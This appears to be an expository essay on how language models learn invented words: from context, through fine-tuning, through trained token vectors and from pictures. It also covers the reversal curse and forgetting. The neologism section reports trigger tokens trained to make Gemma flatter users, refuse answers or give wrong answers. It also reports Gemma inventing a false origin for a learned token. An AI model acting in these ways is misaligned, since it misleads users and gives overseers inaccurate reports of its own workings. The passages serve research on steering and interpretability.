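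Copying also doesn't keep the definitions of two new words separate. If the user adds that a blick is a spoon with a hole in it, the model has to connect each word to its own definition, which researchers call binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) compares three ways a model could do this. It could remember that "blick" was in the second group of words and look there. It could look for the group that contains the word "blick". Or it could keep a direct pointer to the answer, which works only if the answer appears in the text. Earlier experiments had supported the first method, and *Mixing Mechanisms* proposed the other two while studying how the first fails as the number of groups grows.

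Researchers tell the routes apart by copying part of the model's internal state from one text into another and seeing how the answer changes. If a state copied from a text whose answer is in the second group makes the model choose the second group in a different text, the model was using position. This is better evidence than observing where an attention head attends. But these experiments test how a model tracks which item goes with which, and a definition contains more information than a pairing.

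The vector for "dax" must also lose whatever meaning its pieces suggest. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes this as overriding a word's original representation with meaning from the context, and treats it as one of the core operations of a language model. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) traced eight common English idioms through the small model Gemma 2-2B and found that most of the processing took place in the early layers and at the idiom's last tokens. Like an idiom, "dax" has a meaning that doesn't follow from its pieces, so the model may well assemble that meaning at the last piece, "ax". This is only an inference, since the model had learned the idioms' meanings in training.

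Finally, the model turns the vector at the end of the text into a probability for every possible next token. If the model has used the definition, "Yes" should be more likely than "No". Researchers mostly infer whether it has from its answers. If a model correctly answers enough questions that require the definition, it must have combined the definition with what it knew about cups and hands.

The distance between the definition and the question also matters. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) placed an item in a long document with three similar decoys and asked models about it later. When the question contained the item's exact name, models answered correctly about nine times in ten, at distances of about 32,000 tokens for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for Llama-3.1-70B. When the question described the item without sharing any content word with it, they did at least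 as well from a thousand tokens away, but almost never succeeded at the longer distances. So late in a long conversation, a model is much more likely to answer correctly if the user asks about "a dax" than about "that mug for people with weak hands". Both models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### GPT-3 and WinoDict

In the best-known early demonstration, in 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave their new model, GPT-3, definitions of made-up words, and it wrote plausible sentences that used them. Ciaccio and colleagues report that, a year later, Malkin and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred GPT-3's definitions of made-up words to definitions that people had invented. But a plausible sentence isn't strong evidence that a model has used a definition, because a sentence such as "I left my dax in the kitchen" would make sense for almost any household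 object.

*WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023) used questions with right answers, adapted from pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the reader has to say who "they" are. If "feared" becomes "advocated", the answer changes from the councilmen to the demonstrators. The researchers replaced the deciding word with a made-up one and supplied a definition. To "plest" something is to be scared of it, and to "sparn" something is to support it publicly. The reader can't tell who "they" are without the definition.

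The researchers made 496 puzzles like this from two existing collections, Winograd and WinoGrande, and tested several sizes of GPT-3 and of Google's PaLM. They put each of the two candidates in place of the pronoun and measured which one made the rest of the text more probable:

score = ln P(y | x, o₁) − ln P(y | x, o₂)

Here x is the text before the pronoun, o₁ and o₂ are the candidates, and y is the rest of the sentence followed by the definition. A positive score means the model chose o₁. The table shows the largest PaLM's accuracy after five worked examples. Guessing would give about 50%.

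| What PaLM was given | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| The original puzzle with the real word | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| A made-up word, then synonyms for it | 88.4% | 78.2% |
| A made-up word, then its definition | 78.6% | 68.5% |
| A familiar word, then a new definition for it | 75.6% | 60.4% |
| A definition, then the made-up word | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| A made-up word with no definition | 52.0% | 51.9% |

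The models scored lower than on the original puzzles, but not always by the 18 points or more that Eisenschlos and colleagues describe as a consistent drop. In its best condition, PaLM lost 17 points on both collections, and the largest GPT-3 lost 18 points on Winograd but only 11 on WinoGrande. People found the new words harder too. Ten volunteers, who did not have to be native speakers of English, scored 91.7% on the Winograd puzzles and 83.3% on the WinoGrande ones, 5 and 11 points below other people's scores on the originals.

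The bottom row of the table is the most useful for judging whether PaLM used the definitions. Without them, PaLM scored at about chance, so the definitions account for nearly all of its correct answers beyond chance.

Oddly, though, the definition helped more when it came after the sentence. The score in that arrangement partly reflects how well the definition fits the sentence before it, and the model isn't using a definition to interpret what follows. A conversation is more like the definition-first arrangement, where PaLM scored 72% and 63%. Some of that loss had nothing to do with new words. Putting an unnecessary definition in front of an original Winograd puzzle lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 85.5%, so the format itself seems to have interfered with PaLM's performance.

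GPT-3 and PaLM are long out of date, and we can't use these scores to judge current models, but the design is still good.

### Practice at learning words

Ordinary training gives a model practice at learning new words only by accident. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made this practice the main exercise. Its method, Minnow, collects sentences that use the same word and replaces the word with a placeholder. For "swim", the model might read "We ___ in the lake every summer" and "Ducks can ___ before they can fly", and then predict another sentence with the same placeholder. Each exercise, called an episode, had five sentences.

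The next episode uses the same placeholder for a different word, so the model can't store a meaning in the placeholder's vector. It has to work the meaning out again each time from the sentences it has just read. The weights do change during this practice, but what they gain is a general skill. When the researchers test the model, the words are new and the weights stay fixed. (Fine-tuning a model on the very word it is supposed to learn raises different questions, about what lasts.)

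Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on two collections of text. One was speech to children, with 7,790 practice words and 5.8 million tokens. The other also included children's books, adult conversation and encyclopedia articles, and had 15,821 practice words and 7.8 million tokens. A child hears roughly 3 to 12 million words a year, so each collection holds about as much language as a child hears in a year.

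In the main test, a model saw four groups of sentences, each with a different hidden word, and had to decide which group a new sentence belonged to. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The small models were right 72% of the time on the first collection and 77% on the second. Llama-3 8B, a much larger model from Meta trained on far more text, scored 71% and 78%.

This doesn't mean that the small models were as good with language as Llama, because they had practiced this exact format, while Llama was given "dax" in place of ordinary words without such practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the made-up word may have misled Llama. The test also has a shortcut, because a sentence about snow probably belongs with other sentences about snow, whatever the hidden word means.

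A second test removed the shortcut. The model read one sentence with a hidden noun, say, and another with a hidden verb, then chose which of the two words fitted a third sentence on an unrelated subject. Llama scored 64% before fine-tuning with Minnow and 83% after, against 50% for guessing. The fine-tuning also raised its score on the main test with the larger collection from 78% to 87%.

The researchers got this improvement by changing only the vectors for two special tokens, the placeholder and a marker between sentences, and leaving the rest of Llama's existing weights as they were. Such a small change can't have taught Llama much about language. More likely, it could already work out the meanings of words from context, and the new vectors made it clearer that this was the task.

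The fine-tuned model was less reliable when it had to write definitions or sentences of its own. Given one sentence about a collector's verdict on an antique watch, it defined "swiz" as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic", which is close but leaves out the intention to deceive. Given sentences about ancient empires, it inferred that "Hittites" were a people, but one of its own sentences wrongly linked them with a famous symbol from alchemy. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the fine-tuned models' new sentences to those from the original models in three of four comparisons. The exception was the comparison that used the instruction-trained version of Llama and words for blends of two things, such as a cello and a bagpipe.

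### Invented idioms

A definition can also cover a whole phrase. In *Dancing with Deer*, Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) made up ten idioms and gave GPT-4o the meaning of each with one example. They then asked it about a sentence that used an altered form of the idiom. One idiom, "booking a flight for Odysseus", meant suggesting an efficient solution that ignores the point of the process. In its test sentence, students want AI to summarize a novel, and a teacher accuses them of "trying to teleport Odysseus".

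GPT-4o explained that the students' plan would miss the value of engaging with the novel. One human annotator thought the teacher meant that the plan was too complicated and probably wouldn't work, which is further from the definition than GPT-4o's explanation. The researchers judged that GPT-4o had interpreted all ten idioms correctly.

GPT-4o did less well when a question combined idioms. In one question, "drown the cables" meant to overwhelm communication and "dance with the deer" meant to have a deep conversation. The model had to say whether people whose cables were dry were likely to be dancing with different species of deer. GPT-4o answered seven of the ten questions acceptably, and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, answered six.

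A test with ten questions is too small to support Bonial and colleagues' conclusion that only people can reason about such combinations. Two of the three people who took it were among the paper's authors, and the researchers marked the explanations as well as the answers. On the question about the deer, GPT-4o and two of the people all chose "not enough information", but the researchers marked GPT-4o wrong and the people right. A better reason to doubt that GPT-4o can reason about these combinations is that its answers changed quite a lot when the researchers slightly reworded the questions. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

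### Stretching words and holding back

People can use words in new ways, but they don't use them in every way that would make sense. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested both the new uses and the limits on them in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*. "I drank the bottle" uses the name of a container to mean its contents, which linguists call coercion. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat" without having to be told. One explanation is that they have noticed that other people always choose a different wording where "the asleep cat" would have made sense. Linguists call this preemption.

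To test stretching, the researchers used four sentences to show that a "glempkit" was a container and four more to show that a "tropmir" was a substance. They then asked which ending sounded more natural: "Then he sipped the glempkit", which treats a container as its contents, or "Then he chipped the tropmir", which treats a substance as a container. People strongly prefer endings of the first kind.

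The test of holding back used invented adjectives, some that resembled "asleep", such as "asneld", and others that didn't, such as "blelming". If a model shares the human habit of avoiding adjectives like "asleep" before a noun, it should choose "the asneld cat" over "the cat that was asneld" less often than it chooses "the blelming cat" over "the cat that was blelming".

A third, similar test used verbs. English speakers can say "sell her the box" but avoid "pull her the box", so a new verb for pulling or carrying should also sound wrong in that pattern. Again, four sentences showed what kind of action each new verb named.

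The table gives the results for invented words. In the last two columns, a positive number means the model held back where English speakers would be expected to, and zero means it made no distinction.

| | Chose the expected stretched noun | Held back on adjectives (points) | Held back on verbs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 26 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | −10 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 5 | 22.5 |
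| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% | −12.5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 7.5 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 53% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | −45 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 65% | −55 | 5 |

Bonial and colleagues conclude that models stretch words but do not hold back, but the figures for stretching support this for only some of the models. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 came closest to people, while several others were near the 50% expected from guessing. All of them had been above chance with real words such as "bottle". A model's preference for one ending also doesn't show whether it took "sipped the glempkit" to mean drinking what was inside.

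No model held back on adjectives as much as people did, not even GPT-5.4, which had shown a larger gap than people with real words (72.5 points against 58). The small positive figures don't mean much, since 7.5 points is three of the 40 items. The last two figures in that column are also hard to interpret, because they come from comparing the probabilities of the sentences, and this method had found almost no gap even for real words like "asleep".

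GPT-5.4 had noticed the resemblance to "asleep". When the researchers asked it to sort the invented adjectives into restricted and ordinary ones, it got 39 of 40 right. It could identify the restriction but didn't follow it, much like the models in the Potemkin study that defined concepts correctly and then misused them.

With verbs, GPT-5.4 kept a little over half of the distinction it made between real verbs, and GPT-4o-mini kept three quarters. The researchers suggest that this restriction is easier to extend because it depends on the verb's meaning.

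In the adjective test, the models had to treat a new word that looked like "asleep" the way English treats "asleep", and keep it from going before a noun, without being told to. Following a user's instruction never to put "asneld" before a noun is much easier, and these results don't show that a model would fail at it.

### Words coined after training

Real new words, unlike made-up ones, have a history of use and spread because people find them useful. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 recent Korean words and phrases and dated each one to test models on words that appeared after the models' training data ended. These words often contain clues to their meaning, which "dax" does not. "Gapbunssa", for example, means a sudden awkward silence and takes one syllable from each of three words. Because a model could use such clues to guess a word's meaning, they tested every model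 on each word both alone and with help.

On average, 13 commercial models gave an exact definition of only 11% of words that were too new to be in their training data, mostly words whose meaning could be worked out from their parts. When the models were also given one sentence that used the word, the average rose to 31%. They were correct 83% of the time when choosing which of four expressions fitted a gap in a sentence, and they usually chose correctly even when they had been unable to define the word.

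The low scores for definitions partly reflect strict marking. Given one sentence for each new word, GPT-5.6 Sol defined 42% of its words exactly and another 28% partly, but only exact definitions counted. The researchers also ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting. Without human scores on the same task, it is hard to know how often one sentence was not enough to determine the meaning.

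Kim and colleagues also report that a correct definition can fail to change how a model already interprets a familiar word. The task was to identify how each word was formed, for example by joining two whole words or by blending parts of them. Adding the definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for words that appeared after the model was trained, but by only 3.3 points for older words. With definitions, accuracy was slightly higher for the newer words (59.3%) than for the older ones (57.2%).

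A simpler explanation for some of this is that a definition gives little new information to a model that already knows the word. Among the older words, a definition added 5.3 points for those a model had been unable to define and just 0.2 for those it had defined correctly.

But supplying the word's parts along with its definition corrected only 20% to 31% of the remaining errors on older words for three of the strongest models. Kim and colleagues attributed part of the problem to unclear categories, since people also disagreed about which words were blends and which were abbreviations. The task was also about how words are built, so it doesn't show that models keep using an old meaning when a user gives them a new one. WinoDict tested that more directly, and PaLM did worse with new meanings for familiar words than with meanings for made-up words.

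### Is it only pattern completion?

A skeptic could accept all of these scores and still say that the models are completing patterns over concepts they already have. WinoDict is good evidence against the simplest version of this objection, which is that the models reuse the wording of the lesson, as ELIZA did. The definition of "plest" mentions neither councilmen nor demonstrators, and PaLM could only guess without it. Minnow's grammar test is further evidence, because its sentences shared no subject matter.

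A model might instead be translating, replacing "plest" with "fear" and then solving a familiar puzzle. PaLM did much better with synonyms than with definitions, which fits this explanation. To check, Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote 20 more puzzles in which made-up words replaced foreign words that have no one-word equivalent in English, such as the Spanish "estrenar", to wear something for the first time. PaLM scored 76% and GPT-3 scored 68%, in line with their results on the main puzzles. The set is small, but the models didn't seem to need a one-word English synonym. Translation also can't easily account for GPT-4o's explanation of "teleport Odysseus", since nobody had given it a meaning for that phrase.

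The restricted adjectives are better evidence for the skeptic. GPT-5.4 could recognize the pattern but didn't apply it, so its knowledge of how a new word behaves was patchier than a speaker's. But this is a grammatical mistake, and a learner of English could make it while knowing exactly what "asneld" meant.

None of these experiments shows a model going beyond the concepts it started with. "To wear something for the first time" combines familiar ideas in a new way, as SHRDLU's steeple did. A definition helps only a reader who already understands the words in it, whether that reader is a model or a person with a dictionary. This limit gives no reason to think that the model failed to use the definition it was given.

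## Does a taught word last after the conversation ends?

Suppose the user who defined a dax as a cup with two handles opens a new conversation the next day and asks whether a dax would fit on a narrow shelf. The definition is no longer in the context and never changed the weights, so the model can only guess or ask what a dax is.

Developers can make the word last by saving its definition as a note and putting it back into the context later, by fine-tuning the model on text about daxes, or by adding "dax" to the vocabulary as a single token with its own vector. The choice affects both how long the word lasts and what the model can do with it.

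### Saving a note

If a word's definition is saved in notes, software searches the notes for anything related to the user's question and adds it to the context. The model then reads the definition as if the user had just typed it.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, explain why this can work better than training. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" prepares a model to answer "Who did Plato teach?" but helps much less with "Who taught Aristotle?", although the sentence answers that too. If the sentence is in the context, the model can easily answer both.

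The researchers compare this with an old finding that rats can learn something they have no use for at the time. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but ran straight to the right place when they were hungry or thirsty later. The researchers argue that a model's weights mostly store what helps with the training task, and that retrieving the original text makes the rest available.

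Their experiments support this, but they used a retrieval system that always supplied the relevant text. A real system has to find the right note, which is harder when the user describes the thing without naming it. The models also had to learn to use retrieved text, which depended on training examples where information from earlier in the text was useful.

### The same facts in context and in the weights

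Earlier that year, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new facts in both ways (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025). They either put the training documents in the context or fine-tuned the model on the documents and then asked questions without them. They scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it, without showing the model the options.

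The largest set of facts described 110 categories of animals and objects, with made-up words in place of every noun, verb and adjective. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". The model was given the facts that gruds are a type of abmes and that abmes are rony. The tests then covered rephrased facts, reversals (abmes include gruds) and conclusions that combined facts (gruds are rony). Wrong options used words that were true of something else in the set, so the model couldn't succeed just by using which words often appeared together.

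Three smaller sets tested one kind of inference each:

- 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", tested whether the model knew that glon are less dangerous than femp.
- 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", tested whether it could conclude that all troff are yomp.
- Descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", tested whether it could name the person from the description.

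The gap was widest for the celebrities. With the documents in its context, the model was almost always right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, and did worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four names. This happened because some other celebrities had appeared in the training text in both orders, so the model had been trained to write their names after a description, and it chose those names whatever the description was. An untrained model scored about 25%.

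Context also worked better than fine-tuning on the made-up words, but by a smaller margin. In the large set its advantage was moderate, and neither method did well when all the model knew about a category was which larger category it belonged to. Fine-tuning alone did somewhat better than chance on reversals in that set, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. A long context full of unfamiliar words also seems hard to use. The model's in-context scores fell substantially when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

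To fix this, they had the model draw inferences while the facts were in its context, then added those inferences to the training text. Given "trillips are taller than zax", for example, a model could write "zax are shorter than trillips". It could also read one document alongside all the others and write out what they implied together. Fine-tuning on the expanded training text did about as well as putting the facts in context on the celebrity data, and often better on the large dataset.

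Training on inferences drawn from the documents adds no new information, but it makes more of the existing information usable later. It also requires deciding in advance which inferences will matter. The prompt for rewriting single sentences included examples of reversals, so the improvement on reversals came largely from training on the missing direction. The experiments used only the Gemini 1.5 family, which dates from 2024. In a smaller version of the model, fine-tuning on the information worked better than supplying it in context on some tests.

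A model can retrieve even a fact that needs no inference more easily if its training text states the fact in several ways. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, trained a small model on biographies of 1,000 invented people. It answered questions about them much more accurately after reading three wordings of each biography than after reading one. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a model's earlier practice with certain forms of request affects how it later retrieves a new fact. Developers who want a model to remember "dax" would therefore do better to train it on varied sentences and questions than on one repeated definition.

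*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) replaces the usual fine-tuning with a second network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to the model's weights. Training that second network for one small model took about five days on eight powerful chips. Methods that store information in the weights still generally do worse than putting the document in the context.

### Learning "A is B" and missing "B is A"

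Researchers call the failure on the celebrities the reversal curse. It can leave a model able to understand a taught word but unable to recall it from its meaning. A model fine-tuned on "A dax is a cup with two handles" might correctly answer "What is a dax?" but fail to answer "What do you call a cup with two handles?" Some of the children taught "chromium" had similar trouble recalling the name.

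Some true sentences aren't true in reverse. For example, "a dax is a cup" doesn't imply that every cup is a dax. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a reverse question that the original fact answers.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the failure arises in a very simple network. The network stores its knowledge in a grid of numbers, with a column for each name in the question and a row for each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the number in Alice's column and Bob's row. But the question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the number in Bob's column and Alice's row, and the training leaves that number no higher than the numbers for other candidate wives, so the network gives them all the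 same score.

Ma and colleagues then added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which tell the network nothing about who is married to whom. These raise two more cells, the ones where Alice's column meets Alice's row and Bob's meets Bob's. For this one couple, the grid now looks like this:

| Answer | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | ? |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

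Training this kind of network favors grids that are simple in a particular mathematical sense. The simplest way to complete this one is to put a 1 in the empty cell, which makes the two rows identical and gives the right answer to the reverse question. In a real language model with a billion weights, the extra sentences raised accuracy on reverse questions from almost zero to as much as 50%. So predicting text from left to right doesn't make the curse unavoidable.

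More recent models also do much better on facts from their ordinary training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% when asked in reverse. When the researchers showed the models several possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models seem to have stored the connection but had trouble retrieving it.

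This doesn't contradict the near-zero score for the celebrities. Gemini never saw the options in that test, and each fact about the tested celebrities appeared in only one order. A well-known fact probably appears in both orders somewhere in a model's training text, but a fact about a newly taught word may appear in only one.

### One concept or two stored associations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the curse to a failure to connect different representations of the same thing. When a model reads "Tom Smith" in "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", its early layers combine the tokens into a representation of him. When it is about to write "Tom Smith" as an answer, its late layers form another representation. Wang and Sun suggest that the model doesn't recognize that both represent the same person, so what it learns about one doesn't transfer to the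 other.

The researchers tested this with invented facts about pairs of people. The training data stated many facts in both directions, so that a model could learn the general rule, and others in only one. When each person had a single vector, ordinary networks learned to reverse the facts they had seen in only one direction. Their scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means always ranking the right answer first and 0.5 means always ranking it second. When the researchers gave people two-token names, like first and last names, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

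Overlapping names cause a second problem. Suppose a and b are the vectors for two people, and α and β show how strongly each name activates the neurons that produce those vectors. If training calls for changes u_a and u_b, the actual change to a is approximately:

Δa = η × [(α · α) u_a + (α · β) u_b]

Here η sets the size of the training step. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then α · α is 2 and α · β is 1. So a also moves in the direction intended for b, half as strongly as in its own direction. Two made-up words that share a token, such as "dax" and "dap", could interfere with each other in the same way.

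Wang and Sun got reversal to work with named people by making the network predict a representation of the person instead of the name. Reversal worked less well in deeper networks and when more people shared names, and special layers that kept people separate reduced the problem. These results support their explanation, but they had to tell the network where to find each concept, which is hard to do for an ordinary conversation.

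Training a model in both directions is simpler, but it may not produce a single concept. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each training sentence and had models fill them in. For example, a model sometimes had to produce the name "Daphne Barrington" from the description "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". On reversed facts about the celebrities, one model trained this way scored 86% and another 45%, while models given ordinary training scored close to zero. When the researchers never hid the name, the score fell to 0%.

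They then found that the models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart. If the two directions formed a single concept, these representations should have been more similar than those of two unrelated facts. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognize the step from a fact to its reverse. In one type of model, the classifier couldn't distinguish that step from the step to an unrelated fact. In the other, it mostly confused that step with the step to another fact about the same person. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models stored two separate associations.

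That is the best explanation so far, though the evidence has gaps. Each representation was measured just before the model gave its answer, and a fact and its reverse have different answers, so some distance between their representations was inevitable. The distance measurements covered only 20 facts, and the classifier could find only simple, linear relationships. A model could also store a fact and its reverse as two separate associations and still use both well in conversation. The separation would matter when a fact is corrected. If a user trains the model to say that a dax has three handles, it might still answer "dax" when someone asks for the name of a cup with two.

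### What new training can erase

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

They prevented this by having the model rehearse. Before each new task, they saved a copy of the model and had the copy write examples of the old tasks. The model then trained on both kinds of example. In their larger experiments, training minimized a combined score:

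total loss = loss on the new text + λ × loss on the old text

A larger λ protects old knowledge more strongly. The best version of the second term measured how much the model's predictions on the old text had changed. When the researchers taught a version of Llama to write code for designing computer chips, this term prevented almost all loss of general knowledge. They didn't need the model's original training data, because the model could write its own rehearsal text when given only the marker that begins a document.

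Rehearsal doesn't help much if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on so much English and Spanish that it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Large models trained on less text relative to their size had more spare capacity and forgot less.

The forgetting may also be concentrated in particular words. A model uses a vector for each token to calculate how likely that token is to come next. In models with up to 1.4 billion weights, Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced most forgetting to the vectors for tokens that rarely appeared in the new training text. This makes sense because every training step makes the correct token more likely and all the others slightly less likely. A small change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights.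 Repairing the vectors afterward recovered less than 5%. A recently added word could be especially vulnerable if it never appears in the next round of training text.

### Giving the word its own vector

The third method avoids much of this by leaving the existing weights unchanged. Researchers add one token to the vocabulary and give it a vector. When the new token doesn't appear in a conversation, the model behaves exactly as before.

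*CoLLEGe* (Teehan, Lake and Ren, 2024), an early system for modern language models, used a separate network to read a few sentences containing an unknown word and produce a vector for it. The researchers then gave this vector to Llama 2. For "pendant", the sentence described a delicate emerald object hanging from someone's neck, and Llama defined the word as jewelry worn around the neck. From a sentence about acupressure, it linked the word to healing but wrongly treated acupressure as a substance.

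The researchers also took 44 vocabulary questions from a graduate admissions test and replaced the answer choices with new tokens. With one example sentence for each choice, Llama got 35% right using CoLLEGe's vectors, compared with 14% when the sentences were in its context. Guessing would give 8%, and Llama scored 75% with the real words. But the test put the in-context method at a disadvantage by giving each new token a random vector instead of using a made-up word built from existing tokens, so the result doesn't show that a vector is generally better than a definition.

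In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained the vector directly. They froze Google's Gemma 3 4B and added a token, written here as "~short", for the concept of a short answer. Each training example was an ordinary question followed by "Give me a ~short answer", with a short reply to prefer and a normal one to avoid. Training adjusted only the new vector to make the preferred replies more likely.

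They did this for seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers, using 2,100 examples for each. They measured success by how much of the distance the model covered between its normal behavior and the training examples:

score = (result − normal result) / (training examples' result − normal result)

Gemma's normal answers averaged 787 words, and the short training examples averaged 90. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged about 55 words, a score of 105%. The average score across all seven concepts was 92%.

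The word also lasts into a fresh conversation, where "~short" works without a definition or examples. For Gemma, a small model, trained words also worked better than examples in the context. On five of the concepts, Gemma averaged 46% with ten examples in the context and about 100% with the trained words. But the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 96% with the same ten examples, so a capable model may need a trained vector only to remember the word.

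### Asking the model what its new word means

Hewitt and colleagues found that Gemma could often describe the new words, even though its training examples contained no descriptions of them. They call this self-verbalization. When they asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma replied that such responses showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model can easily make up a plausible description of a word, so they tested each description by using it in place of the word. They asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned its replies into a single instruction. They gave Gemma that instruction without the new word and measured whether its behavior changed as it did with the word. They also asked for synonyms and tested those in prompts such as "Give me a precise answer". The table uses the same score as before.

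| What the word made Gemma do | The new word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Write short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Answer in one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Use the word "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flatter the user | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refuse to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Give wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Some synonyms worked although people wouldn't expect them to, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early experiment, they trained Gemma on a new word for single-sentence answers, then asked it for synonyms. Its list included "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It reduced a tiramisu recipe to little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini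 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new word.

Gemma had produced a word with the right effect, but it gave a false explanation of where the meaning came from. It claimed that the token was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and that "lack" came from a list based on that meaning.

### Is a description evidence of understanding?

A good description of a trained word is better evidence than a repeated definition, because the model had no definition to copy. But most of the 12 test questions also contained the instruction that triggered the new behavior, such as "Give me a ~flattery answer". Gemma could have flattered the questioner without describing flattery, and Gemini could have worked out the concept from that. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for using "like" often. A high score therefore shows that Gemma's replies revealed the concept, but not whether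 Gemma described it or only displayed it.

The synonyms have a different problem, because they probably partly reflect the vector each word started from, as well as what training added. The word that made Gemma say "like" and the word for wrong answers both began as copies of the vector for "single". Gemma gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" as synonyms for the first, and "small" and "tiny" for the second. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

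Using the word in new ways is a better test. After training with one form of request, the words still worked fairly well in other wordings (75%), when negated (76%) and in pairs (52%). Training on more varied requests, including negated ones, raised these scores to 96%, 89% and 76%. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained the word "~kidmode" for the model Mistral 7B, using answers for schoolchildren. When asked about language processing, the model gave a simple answer for "~kidmode", a more technical one for "not ~kidmode" and the most technical for "anti-~kidmode", though the training had included neither of the last two phrases. Combining words was harder, and adding "~short" lowered the score for child-friendliness from 6.1 to 4.1 out of 10.

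Together, the descriptions and the flexible use suggest that the model connected the new vector to concepts it already had, but they don't show that it can reliably report what it has learned. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an account of the research for general readers, says that nobody yet knows when this kind of self-description works.

Most of these words also had simple English equivalents. When Park and colleagues told Mistral in plain English to answer briefly, it did about as well as with "~short", and when they told it to write for children, it did better than with "~kidmode". The model already had both concepts, so training only had to connect a new token to each.

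## Can a machine learn a word by being shown the thing?

The new words in those experiments got their meanings from text. Parents often teach a word by holding something up and saying, "This is a dax." A user can do much the same with a vision-language model by uploading a photo of a two-handled cup with that sentence as its caption, then asking whether a second photo shows a dax. The caption doesn't mention cups or handles, so the model has to get the meaning from the picture.

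### How a picture enters the context

A language model works with vectors, so a picture has to be converted into vectors too. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) did this with a system called Frozen. It combined a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers, with a language model trained only on text. The encoder converted each picture into two vectors, each the same length as a token's vector. Frozen put these before the caption, and the language model processed them like two extra tokens.

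The researchers trained the encoder on about three million pictures with captions and left the language model's weights unchanged, which is where the name comes from. Training made the real caption as probable as possible:

log P(caption | picture) = Σ log P(tₗ | v₁, v₂, t₁ … tₗ₋₁)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the picture's vectors, and each t is a token of the caption. If the language model gave "dog" a low probability after a picture of a dog, training adjusted the encoder so that its two vectors would make "dog" more likely. The encoder therefore learned to produce vectors that the language model could already use.

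Frozen could then take several pictures with text between them. To teach it two words, the researchers showed it one picture with the name "dax" and another with the name "blicket", then asked it to name a third. Attention heads can take information from a picture's vectors as they do from a definition, so the model could connect "dax" with the picture beside it.

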